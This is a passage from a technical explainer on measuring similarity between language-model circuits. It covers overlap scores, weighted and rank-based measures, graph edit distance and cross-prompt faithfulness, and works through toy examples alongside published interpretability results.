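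The original circuit has 110 edges, and the circuits for the two variants have 120 and 130. Both contain all 110 original edges, so the union of each pair is the larger circuit, and the percentages, 110/120 (92%) and 110/130 (85%), are IoUs. Both are as high as the circuit sizes allow. Containment of the original circuit is 100% in both variants, so the 92% does not mean that the model dropped 8% of the original circuit.

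The added edges carry information from the extra mentions of Mary to heads already in the original circuit. If edges were compared without regard to token position, many of the added ones would probably match edges in the original circuit, which would raise the edge overlap further.

The search may also have favoured a high overlap, because Nainani and colleagues started from the original circuit and added paths to it. This probably doesn't explain all of the overlap, as they also measured the effects of all the model's heads on the new prompts and found that the same heads mattered most. But the new circuits reproduced only 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference. If some of the remainder depends on edges that the search missed, including them would lower the IoU.

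In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared IOI in GPT-2 Medium with a task in which the model reads about three coloured objects and has to name the colour of one of them. They kept the top 2% of attention heads at each stage of the analysis and reported an overlap of 78%, or 25 of 32 heads. Four other heads belonged only to the IOI circuit and three only to the colour circuit, so the 32 heads are the union and 78% is a node IoU that covers attention heads but not MLP blocks.

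The seven unshared heads include those that help the model choose between possible answers. In IOI, three heads steer attention away from the repeated name, and in the colour task, three different heads pass on information about which object the question is about. The model seems to use largely the same heads to detect a repeated word and copy an answer, but different heads to select which answer to copy. The overlap score counts every head equally, so it would still be 78% if the unshared heads did something peripheral.

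Merullo and colleagues used a different denominator for the greater-than task, in which the model completes a year with a later one. The circuit for this task has 18 components, four of which also occur in the colour circuit and three in the IOI circuit. They reported these overlaps as 22% and 17%, dividing by the size of the greater-than circuit, which measures containment. Dividing by the union, as they did for the 78%, would have given results closer to 10% and 7%. The contrast between the related and unrelated tasks is therefore larger than the percentages suggest.

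They warned that they had no exact way to measure how similar two circuits are, partly because researchers had not agreed on when a component belongs to a circuit. Their results for larger models also call for caution. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output were the same for IOI and the colour task, an IoU of 0.33, while in GPT-2 XL none were. Yet several of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL played the same role on the colour task, such as copying a word to the output, even though they were not among the top ten for that task.

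### Circuits of equal size

If two circuits both have $n$ elements and share a fraction $m$ of them, their intersection has $mn$ elements and their union has $2n - mn$. The number of elements cancels out:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{mn}{2n - mn} = \frac{m}{2 - m}, \qquad m = \frac{2 \times \text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}$$

When two circuits are the same size, an IoU of 0.5 means that they share two thirds of their elements. If they share half, the IoU is only 0.33. IoM, both containments and Dice all equal the shared fraction $m$ in this case, so the choice of measure changes the scale but adds no information.

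Rai and colleagues compared circuits made of the top 5% of edges for versions of the same task that differed in complexity, syntax or subject area. The average edge IoU ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the model, the task and what they varied. This corresponds to sharing about 46% to 80% of edges under the conversion above. They concluded that the circuits share at most a moderate fraction of their edges, but many people would call 80% a large overlap.

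IoU also changes in discrete jumps when circuits are small. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared a model's circuits before and after it was trained to follow instructions. These circuits determined whether the model went along with false statements in the prompts, such as that a footballer plays basketball. Before the analysis, the researchers decided to treat an overlap above 0.6 as high and one below 0.3 as low.

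Pandere and colleagues applied these limits to the top 50 edges in three model families. Llama's two circuits shared 38 of their 50 edges (an edge IoU of 0.61), Gemma's shared 35 (0.54) and Qwen's shared 28 (0.39). Pandere and colleagues described the wiring as preserved in Llama and ambiguous in the other two. With one fewer shared edge, Llama's IoU would have been 0.59 and its wiring would also have been classed as ambiguous. The researchers set the limits in advance, so they could not choose them to suit the results, but a difference of one edge is still not meaningful.

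The comparison of the top ten heads was coarser still. The IoUs ranged from 0.67 (eight shared heads) to 0.82 (nine), with no possible value in between. The heads were chosen by a separate scoring method rather than taken from the endpoints of the top 50 edges, so the gap between node and edge overlap may partly reflect the difference in methods.

### Choosing K

Selecting the top K edges on both prompts removes the size ceiling, but the weak edges that this adds to the simpler prompt's circuit can change the IoU considerably. In the toy circuits:

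- With K = 3, both circuits consist of the chain I→A→C→O, and their IoU is 1.
- With K = 4, P gains A→O and Q gains either I→D or D→O, which have the same score. The IoU falls to 3/5, or 0.60.
- With K = 8, Q is complete, but P needs four more edges. If all of them happen to be in Q, the IoU is 7/9, or 0.78. If none are, it is 3/13, or 0.23.

Suppose the four extra edges in P all have scores below 1, while those along the main chain score 5 or more. These extra edges would have almost no effect on the answer to prompt 1, but they would determine whether the circuits appeared mostly alike or mostly different. A small K avoids this problem but excludes Q's paths through B and D, which do contribute to the answer on prompt 2, so no single K suits both prompts.

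For this reason, some researchers repeat the comparison at several circuit sizes. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses both the top 2.5% and top 5% of edges. Li and Subramani plot the average overlap between six tasks against K to check that their findings do not depend on one size. At their main setting of 10%, the most similar circuits were usually those for two sets of multiple-choice science questions, with IoUs between 0.76 and 0.96 when the nodes were whole components.

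*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) reports node and edge IoU over a range of K for language models that grade text, for example by rating from 1 to 5 how grammatical a sentence is or how similar two sentences are. In Gemma-3-12B, node IoU was higher than edge IoU at every K for every pair of tasks compared. At K = 200, three of these pairs had node IoUs of 0.61, 0.62 and 0.49, while edge IoUs across six pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.42.

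They also compared circuits for different wordings of the same task. In one version, they reworded the instruction. In the other, they also renamed the labels, for instance changing "Premise" and "Hypothesis" to "Statement A" and "Statement B". The table gives the edge IoU and then the node IoU between each version's circuit and the circuit for the original wording.

| Model and task | Change to the prompt | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 |
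|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, sentence similarity | instruction reworded | 0.621 / 0.814 | 0.596 / 0.736 | 0.665 / 0.797 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sentence similarity | labels renamed as well | 0.177 / 0.451 | 0.316 / 0.506 | 0.424 / 0.550 |
| Gemma-3-12B, whether one sentence follows from another | instruction reworded | 0.542 / 0.509 | 0.536 / 0.577 | 0.535 / 0.716 |
| Gemma-3-12B, whether one sentence follows from another | labels renamed as well | 0.394 / 0.550 | 0.431 / 0.615 | 0.444 / 0.575 |

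In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits found before and after renaming the labels share about 30% of their edges with K = 50 and about 60% with K = 200. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that many of the strongest edges are tied to the labels themselves. That would explain why the overlap is lowest when the circuit contains only those edges, although overlap by chance also tends to rise with K. A paper could therefore conclude that renaming the labels mostly changes the circuit or mostly preserves it, depending on which K it reported.

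The node and edge curves do not always move together either. When Feldhus and colleagues reworded the instruction for Gemma-3-12B, edge IoU stayed at about 0.54 while node IoU rose from 0.51 to 0.72. This was one of only two cases out of 36 in which edge IoU exceeded node IoU at K = 50.

Circuits with the same K can still differ in size in this study, because Feldhus and colleagues ranked edges at individual token positions, kept the top K, and only then merged edges that connect the same two components at different positions. If one circuit uses a connection at ten positions and the other uses it at one, the first ends up with fewer distinct edges. The percentages of shared edges above are therefore approximate, and unequal sizes can still limit the maximum intersection-over-union after top-K selection.

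Even when K is fixed, the attribution method can also change the result. Feldhus and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different rule for tracing scores backwards through the model. With K still at 200 and the same prompts, edge IoUs between tasks in Gemma-3-12B rose from 0.16–0.42 to 0.52–0.57. Two of the three node IoUs barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.62 and from 0.62 to 0.65, while the third rose from 0.49 to 0.66. An edge IoU of 0.4 from one study and 0.55 from another may therefore reflect different scoring rules, even if both used the same model and kept the same number of edges.

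## Weighted edge overlap and graph edit distance

IoU ignores attribution scores once they have determined which edges belong to a circuit. In circuit P, C→O has a score of 8 and A→O has a score of 1, but each counts as one edge. An edge that scores just below the cut-off doesn't count at all.

In the extreme case, attention heads have equal scores, and the overlap can depend on how ties are broken. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares circuits from different versions of a small transformer that predicts the next step of a proof. The versions' top ten heads overlapped heavily when a fixed rule decided which tied heads to keep, but the overlap fell sharply when the choice was random. The fixed rule had presumably favoured the same heads across versions.

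Measures that use edge scores are less sensitive to the cut-off, because edges near it usually have low scores and contribute little. However, these measures require decisions about the scale and sign of the scores, which can affect the result as much as the choice of K affects IoU.

### Weighted Jaccard similarity

The simplest weighted measure replaces the counts in IoU with sums of scores:

$$J_w(P,Q) = \frac{\sum_e \min(p_e, q_e)}{\sum_e \max(p_e, q_e)}$$

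Here $p_e$ and $q_e$ are the scores of edge e in the two circuits, with 0 for an edge that a circuit lacks. The formula assumes that no score is negative. If every edge in each circuit has a score of 1, the result is the ordinary edge IoU.

For P and Q, the smaller scores add up to 6 + 5 + 8 = 19. The larger ones add up to 38 on the shared chain and 13 on the other six edges, for a total of 51. The weighted Jaccard similarity is therefore 19/51, or 0.37, only slightly higher than the unweighted 0.33. This seems low for two circuits with the same strongest edges. It happens because every score on the chain is twice as high in Q, so half of the chain's weight in Q counts as a difference.

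### Putting the scores on one scale

Attribution scores tend to be larger on prompts where the clean and corrupted outputs are further apart. That gap can depend on details such as how strongly the corrupted prompt favours the wrong answer. Comparing raw scores across prompts would then partly measure differences in this gap.

One solution is to divide each score by the circuit's total, which is 20 for P and 50 for Q.

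| Edge | Share in P | Share in Q | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I→A | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| A→C | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| C→O | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| A→O | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| I→B, B→C and B→O together | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| I→D and D→O together | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.24 |

The weighted Jaccard similarity rises to 0.76/1.24, or 0.61. The numerator, 0.76, is the share of attribution that the two circuits place on the same edges.

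Scaling removes the information that the chain had twice as much effect on prompt 2. It also makes each edge's share depend on the rest of the circuit. The score of I→A doubles from P to Q, but its share falls from 0.30 to 0.24 because Q has other paths. A reader who saw only the shares might conclude that the edge mattered less on prompt 2.

Dividing by the output gap avoids this. Suppose the gap between the clean and corrupted outputs is 8 on prompt 1 and 16 on prompt 2. The chain then has the same scores in both circuits, and the circuits differ only in the edges that one lacks. The similarity is 19/26, or 0.73. So the same two circuits can have a weighted Jaccard similarity of 0.37, 0.61 or 0.73, depending on the scale. Dividing by the gap seems better for testing whether a path accounts for the same part of the behaviour on both prompts, while dividing by the total is better for studying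 how the model distributes the effect among paths.

Attribution graphs need a different adjustment because the standard method measures a node's influence on several likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so the totals depend on how confident the model is. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) instead gives a single target token a weight of 1 and traces influence back from there. Each node's influence is then its share of the attribution to that token, which can be compared between graphs.

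They used this to compare graphs for the same prompt before and after editing a fact in Gemma-2 2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. They then ranked features by how much their place in the graph had changed and altered the top-ranked ones in the unedited model. Features chosen by a score that combined changes in activation and influence affected the output much more than random features did, but features chosen by changes in their edges alone did no better than random ones. The edges whose weights differ most may therefore not explain why the outputs differ, although the comparison covered only 12 edits, and comparing graphs for the same prompt is simpler than comparing graphs for two different prompts.

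### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity treats each circuit as a list of scores and measures the angle between the two lists:

$$\cos(P,Q) = \frac{\sum_e p_e q_e}{\sqrt{\sum_e p_e^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_e q_e^2}}$$

Multiplying all the scores in one circuit by the same positive number doesn't change this measure, so the scores need no separate scaling. For P and Q, the measure is 250 / (11.2 × 23.0), or 0.97.

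The value is so high because the formula squares the scores. Q's five extra edges have 24% of its total score but less than 6% of its total squared score. Cosine similarity therefore mainly measures whether the strongest edges match, and it can exceed 0.9 even when there are real differences among the weaker edges.

The scale is also compressed near 1. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees and a cosine of 0.95 to about 18 degrees, so the angle can more than double when the cosine falls by 0.04. To tell whether 0.95 is low, a researcher would need to compare it with the cosine for two samples of the same kind of prompt.

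Scores can also be summed over larger parts of the model before they are compared. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) does this for anchoring, the tendency of a number in the prompt to pull an estimate towards it. It calculates each layer's share of attribution for low and high anchors, then the Pearson correlation between the two lists. (Pearson correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting each list's average.) The two kinds of anchor had their effects at nearly identical depths in each model, but their circuits shared only about two thirds of their edges when each contained the top 5%. Two prompts can depend on the same layers through different connections, so a correlation between layer shares is weak evidence of edge overlap.

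### Edges with opposite effects

An edge can increase the metric on one prompt and reduce it on another. Suppose A→C had a score of −10 on prompt 2 instead of 10. If the researcher took absolute values first, none of the results for P and Q would change. If the researcher kept the signs, cosine similarity would fall from 0.97 to 0.58.

The weighted Jaccard formula needs a small change to handle negative scores, since its minima could otherwise be negative. One option is to treat each edge's positive and negative scores as separate elements. If A→C helps on one prompt and hurts on the other, it then adds nothing to the numerator, while both of its shares, 0.25 and 0.20, go into the denominator. The scaled similarity falls from 0.61 to 0.56/1.44, or 0.39.

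When researchers select edges by absolute score, an edge can appear in both circuits even if it helps on one prompt and hurts on the other. Comparing only the edge sets would count that edge as a match, so detecting the difference requires the original signed scores.

If only the edges with the highest signed scores are kept, an edge that helps on prompt 1 and hurts on prompt 2 would be in the first circuit but missing from the second, as if it had no effect on prompt 2. The edge would count as a mismatch, but the comparison wouldn't show that its effect had reversed.

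### Edges that are strong on every prompt

Weighting by score gives more influence to important edges, including those that are important for almost everything the model does, such as the edge from the input to the first MLP block in GPT-2 small. If P and Q also shared a direct edge from I to O that accounted for half of each circuit's total score, their scaled weighted Jaccard similarity would rise from 0.61 to 0.79, even though the other edges were unchanged.

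The effect is larger when the rest of the circuits differ. If I→O were the only shared edge, and the other edges had the same scores as before but connected different nodes, the unweighted IoU would be 1/13 (0.08), the weighted Jaccard similarity 0.33, and the cosine similarity 0.79. A single edge that carries almost no information about the two prompts could therefore produce a high cosine similarity.

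A researcher can check whether a few strong edges dominate the similarity score by listing the edges that contribute most to the numerator, or by recalculating the score without the strongest edges. If removing one edge makes the score drop sharply, the original score was a poor description of the circuits.

### Rank correlation and circuit stability

Rank correlation limits the influence of very high scores by replacing each edge's score with its rank. Spearman's ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. It is 1 if the edges are in the same order on both prompts and −1 if the order is reversed.

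The value of ρ depends on which edges are ranked. If missing edges are given a score of 0, ρ between P and Q is 0.59 over all 15 possible edges, 0.65 over the nine edges in at least one of the circuits, and 1 over the three edges in both.

A real model has tens of thousands of edges. Those that barely affect the answer far outnumber the strong ones, and their order can be largely noise. Hanna and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested how well attribution methods approximate activation patching. They used Kendall correlation, which depends on how many pairs of edges two rankings put in the same order. Over all edges, plain EAP's ranking agreed with activation patching better than EAP-IG's did. However, EAP-IG agreed better on roughly the top 50 edges, and its circuits were often more faithful. Hanna and colleagues concluded that a correlation over all edges was a flawed guide.

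Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, nevertheless uses Spearman's ρ over the whole computation graph to ask whether a model handles different versions of a task in the same way. Instead of selecting edges, Sun keeps a score for each one and calls the full set of scores a soft circuit:

$$c_s(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_s}\left[L(M_{-e}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\right]$$

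$D_s$ is the distribution of prompts and answers for subtask s, $M$ is the model, and $M_{-e}$ is the model with edge e ablated. The score is the average change in the metric L when the edge is ablated. Gradient methods such as EAP can estimate it.

A task can often be divided into subtasks in several ways. For addition, one could separate problems by the number of digits or by whether they require carrying. Sun calls a model ε-circuit stable on a task if

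$$\inf_{S \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim S}\left[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\right] > \varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is a collection of such divisions. The expression takes the average similarity between two subtasks drawn at random from a division, then uses the division with the lowest average. Common subtasks count for more than rare ones. Two soft circuits are α-equivalent if their ρ is at least α.

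Sun tested this on addition in Gemma-2 2B, using 64 subtasks, one for each combination of digit lengths when both numbers have one to eight digits. With α = 0.6, the soft circuits formed about five clusters, including one for numbers of equal length, one for lengths that differ by a digit, and separate ones for problems where the first number was longer and problems where the second was longer. With α = 0.4, all 64 subtasks were in a single cluster. As α approached 1, each subtask ended up in its own cluster.

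The number of clusters changed quickly between these extremes, with about 80% of them appearing as α rose from 0.58 to 0.79. A visualisation that did not depend on α also separated the five groups, which suggests that they were not just a product of the threshold. But α-equivalence is not transitive. Subtask 2 can have a ρ of 0.6 with both subtask 1 and subtask 3, while subtasks 1 and 3 have a ρ well below 0.6 with each other. Sun's clusters are chains of α-equivalent pairs, so two members of a cluster need not be α-equivalent to each other.

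The clusters corresponded to differences in performance. Order doesn't matter in addition, but Gemma's accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20% between a subtask and the one with the number lengths swapped, and it was generally higher when the longer number came first. Sun argues that the model had not fully learned that order is irrelevant. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation between circuits and accuracy, and the prompts also differed in length. Sun infers from the single cluster at α = 0.4 that all the subtasks use some of the same components. A ρ of 0.4 would be more informative alongside the value for a task unrelated to addition.

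A second experiment suggests that higher similarity isn't always better. Sun gave phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, expressions made of "True", "False" and logical operators. If the only operator is "not", adding parentheses can't change the answer, so a model that had learned this could use the same circuit either way. Sun ran a permutation test, shuffling the soft circuits between expressions with and without parentheses, and found a significant difference between the two groups. Adding parentheses also reduced performance by 40%. When the expressions also included "and", parentheses could change the answer. The soft circuits differed again, as they should have, and performance was more stable.

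For a third task, judging whether statements about sports are plausible, Sun split the prompts randomly into five groups. Prompting Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to reason step by step raised the average ρ between the groups. Sun acknowledges that random groups are not really subtasks, so this result concerns how much soft circuits vary between samples of the same kind of prompt.

### Graph edit distance

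Graph edit distance measures how much one graph would have to change to become another. The permitted changes are inserting, deleting or substituting nodes and edges, and each has a cost chosen by the researcher. Many sequences of edits can lead from one graph to the other, and the distance is the total cost of the cheapest. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) uses this definition for graphs of a model's written reasoning. For two circuits it can be written as

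$$\text{GED}(P, Q) = \min_{s \,\in\, S} \; \sum_{x \,\in\, s} \text{cost}(x)$$

with $S$ for the set of all edit sequences that turn P into Q, and $x$ for a single edit in the sequence $s$.

With circuits from the same model, the simplest rule is that a component can only match itself. The only sensible way to turn P into Q is then to insert nodes B and D, delete the edge A→O, and insert the five edges that only Q has. If every edit counts as 1, the distance is 2 + 6 = 8, which is the number of nodes and edges that belong to one circuit but not the other. Together the circuits have 15 distinct nodes and edges, so the normalised distance is 8/15, or 0.53. One minus this is 7/15, the IoU of nodes and edges taken together.

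When the nodes are fixed, unit-cost edit distance therefore adds nothing to IoU except combining nodes and edges into a single number. Work on other graphs also compares only the edges. For example, *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025) compares edge sets directly because its graphs have a fixed set of nodes, and *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (2024) assigns a cost of 1 to inserting or deleting an edge and 0 to everything else.

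Rai and colleagues use a closely related method to group prompts. They score every edge on each prompt, then keep the smallest set of top-magnitude edges that accounts for 99% of the total attribution. This turns each prompt into a list of ones and zeros, so the scores determine how many edges are kept but aren't used after that. The squared distance between two lists is the number of edges that only one of the prompts has, which is the same as the unit-cost edit distance for edges. They then compress each list to 20 numbers and group the prompts with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearest cluster centre.

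On a mixture of IOI prompts and repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, the method produced seven clusters, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. It was less reliable at distinguishing prompts within a task. It separated all seven pairs of prompt variants whose circuits had failed on each other's prompts, but for other pairs the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups. Rai and colleagues present the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, to be tested by running the circuits.

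### Edit distance with weighted costs

Hanna and colleagues suggested weighted graph edit distance in 2024, after finding that circuits with similar overlap could differ greatly in how well they worked on each other's tasks. They attributed this largely to which edges the circuits shared, and thought a distance that weighted edges by importance might avoid the problem. Using it would require researchers to publish edge scores along with their circuits, which Hanna and colleagues encouraged.

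The natural choice is to make the cost of changing an edge equal to the change in its score. Inserting or deleting an edge then costs its full score. If nodes are fixed and cost nothing, the edit distance is the sum of the absolute differences, known as the L1 distance:

$$d = \sum_e |p_e - q_e|$$

The scaled scores of P and Q differ by 0.19 on the chain, 0.05 on A→O and 0.24 on Q's other edges, so $d$ is 0.48. Half of this, 0.24, is the total variation distance, which is the share of attribution that would have to move to make the circuits the same.

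This distance contains the same information as weighted Jaccard similarity. The difference between two scores is the larger minus the smaller, so $d$ is the sum of the maxima minus the sum of the minima. Both circuits' scores add up to 1, so the maxima and minima together add up to 2. The sums are therefore $1 + d/2$ and $1 - d/2$, and

$$J_w = \frac{2 - d}{2 + d}$$

With $d$ = 0.48 this gives 1.52/2.48, or 0.61, as before. Weighted edit distance with fixed nodes therefore ranks pairs of circuits in the same order as weighted Jaccard similarity on the same scaled scores.

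Few studies have used either measure to compare circuits from different prompts. The clearest example is *Reforming the Mechanism*, in which Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) wanted to correct one kind of logical error in a model without affecting its other reasoning. Their prompts were based on templates from propositional logic, such as inferring that A is false from "if A then B" and "B is false". They averaged EAP scores over several prompts for each template, kept the highest-scoring edges and calculated the distance between the resulting circuits in three ways.

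Two of the three distances they describe as complementary are the same, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Their weighted edit distance divides the sum of the absolute differences by the sum of the maxima. Each difference is the larger score minus the smaller one, so the result is one minus the weighted Jaccard similarity, which is how they define Jaccard distance. Agreement between these two measures therefore provides no additional evidence. Their formulas also use unscaled scores, so a template with a larger output gap could seem further from the others for that reason alone.

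Lei and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-3B on examples of one template and measured how much its accuracy changed on another. The change tended to be smaller when the circuits were further apart, and this held for all three distances and across different samples of the data. They call this the Circuit-Interference Law and describe interference as directly proportional to overlap, but the negative correlation between distance and interference supports only the weaker claim that interference tends to rise with overlap. They measured interference as the absolute change in accuracy, so an improvement on the other template counts the same as a decline. Even so, the result suggests that weighted overlap gives some information about how the model will behave, at least when someone changes its weights.

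### Matching different nodes

Edit distance can capture similarity that edge overlap misses if one node can be substituted for another. Suppose the model copies a name to the output with one attention head on the first prompt and a different head on the second. A comparison with fixed nodes would treat these heads as unrelated. If substituting one for the other added little to the edit distance, the distance would reflect the similarity of the circuits' structures.

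P and Q illustrate the risk. If A in P is replaced with B, P's four edges become I→B, B→C, C→O and B→O, all of which are in Q. P then lacks only nodes A and D and four edges, so the distance is 6 plus the cost of replacing A. If that cost is less than 2, the total is below 8, and the edit distance would match A in P with B in Q. This match would be strange, because Q also contains A, with the same strong edges as in P.

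Weighted costs make this mistake less likely. On the scaled scores, pairing A with B costs 1.12 even if the replacement adds no cost, compared with 0.48 for leaving A as it is. But the weights don't determine how much it should cost to replace one head with another that really is similar. If every replacement has zero cost, the distance measures only the shape of the circuits, and if the cost is high enough, the distance is the same as with fixed nodes.

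The edit costs must therefore be based on something other than the circuits' shapes. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* offers one possible basis. It summarises the signals that each attention head receives as a vector, then compares the vectors of every head in one circuit with those of every head in another, rather than only comparing heads with the same layer and number. A researcher could assign a low edit cost to replacing a head with one that receives similar signals. However, the vectors cover only the information that determines where the heads attend, so two heads with similar vectors could still write different information to the residual stream. Replacing one head with the other in the model and measuring the effect would be a more direct test, but would take much more compute.

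Allowing replacements also makes the distance hard to calculate. The problem is NP-hard, and the time needed by every known exact method can grow extremely fast with the size of the graphs. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* gives the complexity of an exact search as the number of nodes in one graph raised to the power of the number in the other. That is about 1,300 for P and Q, but 10<sup>200</sup> for two circuits of 100 nodes each. *GRAIL* (2025), which describes a method for approximating the distance, notes that exact solutions for training such methods can feasibly be computed only for graphs of around ten nodes. Restricting replacements, for instance to heads in neighbouring layers, would reduce the search but could exclude the correct match.

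Lei and colleagues' third measure, optimal transport, avoids this search. It treats each circuit's scaled scores as a quantity spread over its edges and finds the smallest total movement, measured as amount times distance, that turns one distribution into the other. The distance between two edges can depend on how similar they are, for example in their layers, heads and token positions. If all different edges are 1 apart, the distance between P and Q is the total variation distance, 0.24. If edges with the same sender or the same receiver are only 0.5 apart, the distance between P and Q falls to 0.14.

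Optimal transport is much easier to compute than edit distance with replacements, but it moves the attribution on each edge separately. It could match I→A with I→B while matching A→C with an edge that doesn't involve B, so a small distance does not guarantee that the nodes can be paired consistently. In Lei and colleagues' experiment, the transport distance correlated with interference in the same direction as the simpler measure.

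## Running one prompt's circuit on another prompt

Overlap and edit distance compare two circuits without running them. Another approach is to keep only one prompt's circuit, ablate the rest of the model, and test whether the model still gives the right answer on a second prompt. The share of the model's behaviour that remains is the circuit's cross-prompt faithfulness. Unlike a count of shared edges, this measure depends on what the edges do. Two circuits could share 90% of their edges and still fail on each other's prompts if the other 10% included the edge from the input to the first MLP block.

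### The procedure

The test uses two sets of prompts, each with clean and corrupted versions. A set can be as small as one pair.

1. Extract a circuit from set 1.
2. Run the full model on the corrupted prompts of set 2 and store the activations.
3. Run the model on the clean prompts of set 2. The edges in the set 1 circuit work as usual, but every other edge carries the stored activation from the corrupted run.
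4. Calculate faithfulness, using the full model's results on set 2 as the scale.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a circuit extracted from set 2, and divide the first score by the second.

For step 3, Hanna and colleagues set the input of each node v to

$$\sum_{u} \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 otherwise, and $z'_u$ is u's output in the corrupted run. The other output, $z_u$, comes from the current run, in which u's own inputs may already be partly corrupted. An edge in the circuit is therefore of little use on set 2 if the edges that should supply its sender are missing.

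Suppose the full model's logit difference on set 2 is 4.0 on the clean prompts and −1.0 on the corrupted ones. With only the set 1 circuit intact, it is 2.5. The faithfulness of the transferred circuit is

$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'} = \frac{2.5 - (-1.0)}{4.0 - (-1.0)} = 0.70$$

If set 2's own circuit gives a logit difference of 3.5, its faithfulness is 4.5/5, or 0.90. The ratio is 0.70/0.90, or 0.78. Dividing by 0.90 accounts for the behaviour that even a circuit extracted from set 2 loses.

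Some papers use a different scale. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the measure used for the original IOI circuit, which divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's without subtracting the corrupted baseline. On this measure, the transferred circuit would score 2.5/4.0, or 63%, and a circuit with no edges would score −25%. Rai and colleagues subtract the baseline but compare the two circuits by their difference, here 0.20, instead of their ratio.

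The difference is safer than the ratio when set 2's own circuit is poor. For example, Rai and colleagues used plain EAP to extract a circuit from questions about which object is in a box. In Qwen2.5-7B, this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.25 on its own task, while a circuit from a mixture of these questions and IOI prompts reached 0.62. The ratio is about 2.5, mainly because the circuit from the box questions alone was so poor.

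### Scores above 1, below 0 and without meaning

Faithfulness exceeds 1 when the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This can happen if the circuit leaves out components that work against that answer. In the invented case, a logit difference of 4.5 would give a score of 1.1. If the aim is to reproduce the model's behaviour, a score above 1 is no better than a score of 1.

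The score is negative when the circuit does worse than the corrupted baseline. In GPT-2 small, a circuit that Rai and colleagues extracted from repeated sequences of names had a faithfulness of −0.47 on IOI. Some of its edges presumably carried information that favoured the wrong name. A negative score can't be read as a share of the behaviour, even after dividing it by another score.

A more serious problem arises when the full model barely distinguishes the clean prompts from the corrupted ones. If its logit difference is 0.2 on the clean prompts and 0.1 on the corrupted ones, a circuit with a logit difference of 0.15 scores 0.5 and one with 0.25 scores 1.5. In the earlier example, the same increase of 0.1 would raise the score by only 0.02.

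When Rai and colleagues replaced lettered boxes with coloured ones, Qwen2.5-7B named the right object out of two on only 57% of the prompts. The circuit extracted from these prompts had a faithfulness of 0.57, and the circuit from the lettered version scored 2.49. Rai and colleagues excluded this comparison because resampling the test prompts could change the score by about 122 percentage points.

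They estimated this figure, which they call a noise floor, by drawing two random samples with replacement from the test prompts and measuring the same circuit's faithfulness on each. They did this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the difference. The median noise floor for the other variants was 5.6 percentage points, but the largest was 21.9, more than the shortfall of 20 points in the invented case. The estimate covers only the variation caused by the choice of test prompts. Extracting the circuit again from new prompts could change the score further.

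The score also depends on the method of averaging. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) averages the numerator and the denominator over all prompts before dividing, which prevents a few prompts with tiny denominators from dominating the result. Feldhus and colleagues calculate a score for each prompt and report the median. A comparison of two individual prompts can't use either safeguard, so it should at least include the raw values $m$, $b$ and $b'$.

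### Large circuits transfer more easily

Cross-prompt faithfulness can depend on which circuit is run on which prompt. In the toy example, circuits P and Q have the same main mechanism, but Q has twice as many edges. Running Q on prompt 1 preserves the whole main chain and loses only the weak edge A→O. Running P on prompt 2 also preserves the chain but loses everything that passes through B and D. If the contributions to the output simply added up, Q would recover 8/9 (0.89) of the effect on prompt 1, and P would recover at most 16/21 (0.76) of the effect on prompt 2.

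Hanna and colleagues found a larger asymmetry between two tasks in GPT-2 small. The circuit for naming a word's category, which was much bigger than the others, had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the task of naming a capital's country. The circuit for naming a capital's country had a faithfulness of 0.2 on the category task.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern within a single task. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, which were rare in some prompts and common in others. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on prompts with rarer words gave the right answer on 92.1% of prompts with common words, while circuits found on prompts with common words were right on 71.7% of prompts with rarer ones. The circuits for the rarest words contained 3.2% of the model's edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common words.

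Size seems to be at least part of the explanation. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and transfer was better in the opposite direction in four of the five models.

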